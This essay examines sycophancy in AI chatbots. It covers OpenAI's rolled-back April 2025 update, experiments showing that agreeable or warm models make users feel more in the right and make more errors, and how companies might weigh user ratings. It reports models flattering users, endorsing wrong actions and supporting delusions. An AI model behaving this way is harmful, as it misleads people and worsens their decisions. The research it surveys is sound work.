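Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they had no figures to set against the favorable results, and OpenAI decided to release the update.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT started to praise virtually any idea a user proposed and even supported delusions. OpenAI wrote that the model was also fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about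 a day.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even if user tests looked good.

We can't tell from the account how much the thumbs signal contributed, or whether ratings alone caused the problem. Users' reactions also helped end it, because OpenAI was monitoring their feedback over the weekend. A person may like one flattering reply but become suspicious after twenty, so OpenAI's mistake may have been asking users too early rather than listening to them too much.

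### Agreement and warmth in experiments

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common agreeable answers are, then tested how they affect people. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

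In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight rounds, those with the agreeable model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that tested the two models on satisfaction or expected return visits would have picked the agreeable one.

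Nobody knows who was right in those 800 conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Two other experiments largely avoid this problem by having 1,605 people imagine themselves in situations where Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects in these experiments were larger. Still, Cheng and colleagues tested only endorsing and disapproving replies, because people often took neutral ones as approval. Their results show that an extreme amount of agreement is harmful, but not what amount is best.

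One of the experiments also varied the model's tone. A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the model agreeing with people, whether it was friendly or not. This suggests that a company could choose the tone, like the wording of a hedge, based on what users like, if it can do so without changing the substance of the answers.

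Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content, and then trained five models on the results. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions with known answers. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in its main analysis is 7.4. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when users said they were sad, and 11 points higher when users stated a false belief.

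Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the errors. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers only instructed a model to be warm, which is closer to what a ChatGPT user does with a style setting.

The five models date from 2024, and a company with more elaborate training might avoid the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, and leave open whether it would work. Until a company has checked that its own training avoids the loss, it can't treat warmth as purely a matter of style, because users who vote for a friendlier model may unknowingly get one that makes more medical errors.

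### Who decides what is good for users?

A company that responded to this evidence by overriding what users want could be accused of paternalism. Adults are entitled to make their own choices when they bear the consequences, including choices that others think are bad for them. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort more than an accurate assessment of how they handled the funeral, and that isn't a mistake a company needs to correct.

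Developers also make mistakes. OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025, and in August it wrongly expected that users wouldn't want GPT-4o back. Anthropic tested Claude Code's word limit for weeks without noticing the harm. Independent researchers make mistakes too. Both raters in Sadi and colleagues' study marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team later had to correct 247 labels. A company that claims to know what is good for its users can use that claim to defend whatever is cheapest to provide.

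The objection is much stronger against overriding people's goals than against correcting their beliefs. Someone who turns off caveats probably wants to read less, not to be wrong more often without realizing it. A model can serve both aims by writing "about 70% sure" and leaving out the paragraph of warnings. But if a user knows the risk and still prefers a plain answer to a question that affects only them, a company that insists on the warning puts its own priorities above theirs.

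Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that companies should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. They place responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", given by people who have no real opinion, to genuine preferences. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A company that ignores a rating that expresses no preference doesn't override anyone's wishes, but it needs evidence that the rating expresses none. Otherwise it could dismiss any inconvenient opinion as not genuine.

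A company can avoid much of the dispute by asking users for ratings later. Suppose 100 people compare a confident answer with the same answer marked "70% sure", and 60 prefer the confident version. A week later, 30 of the 100 have learned that the answer to their question was wrong, and all 30 now prefer the marked version. If the other 70 split in the same proportion as before, 42 people still prefer the confident version and 58 prefer the marked one. The company can then follow the majority and choose the marked version without overruling users' preferences.

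Hindsight can also mislead. People whose answer turned out to be right may decide that the warning was a nuisance. If 80% of those 70 prefer the confident version, that version wins again with 56 votes. It would be fairer to have each person judge twenty answers together, including the ones that proved wrong. People seem to learn from results they can see. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did.

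Raters can also make informed judgments without waiting for the consequences if the company tells them which answers are wrong before they vote. For advice about a quarrel, it could show them the other person's account. This matters because users never see some consequences. If a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing, that person may never learn that the friendship could have been saved.

### What long-run data would show

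Most of these experiments measured reactions to a single answer or conversation. To find out how closely a default should follow the amounts users like best, a company would need to record what people want and then what happens to them over several months.

The company could ask volunteers how much hedging they like, then randomly assign each of them either a model that hedges that much or one that conveys its doubt as accurately as it can. In both groups, the wording and length should suit the user, so that only the amount of doubt expressed differs. The company would measure how often people acted on wrong answers and how long they spent checking right ones. To run a similar test on agreement, it could ask users whether their conflicts had ended and, with permission, ask the other person as well. It would need about 14,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, to have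 an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9% in the share who acted on a seriously wrong answer.

At the end, the company would show participants their results and let them choose a setting again. If people who got the amount of hedging they first asked for did as well as the others, their first choices were a sound basis for the default. If they did worse and then changed their minds, the company should use their later choices. Some may see that they did worse and still want their original setting. They would be giving up accuracy for something they value more, and if this harms no one else, the company would have little reason to refuse.
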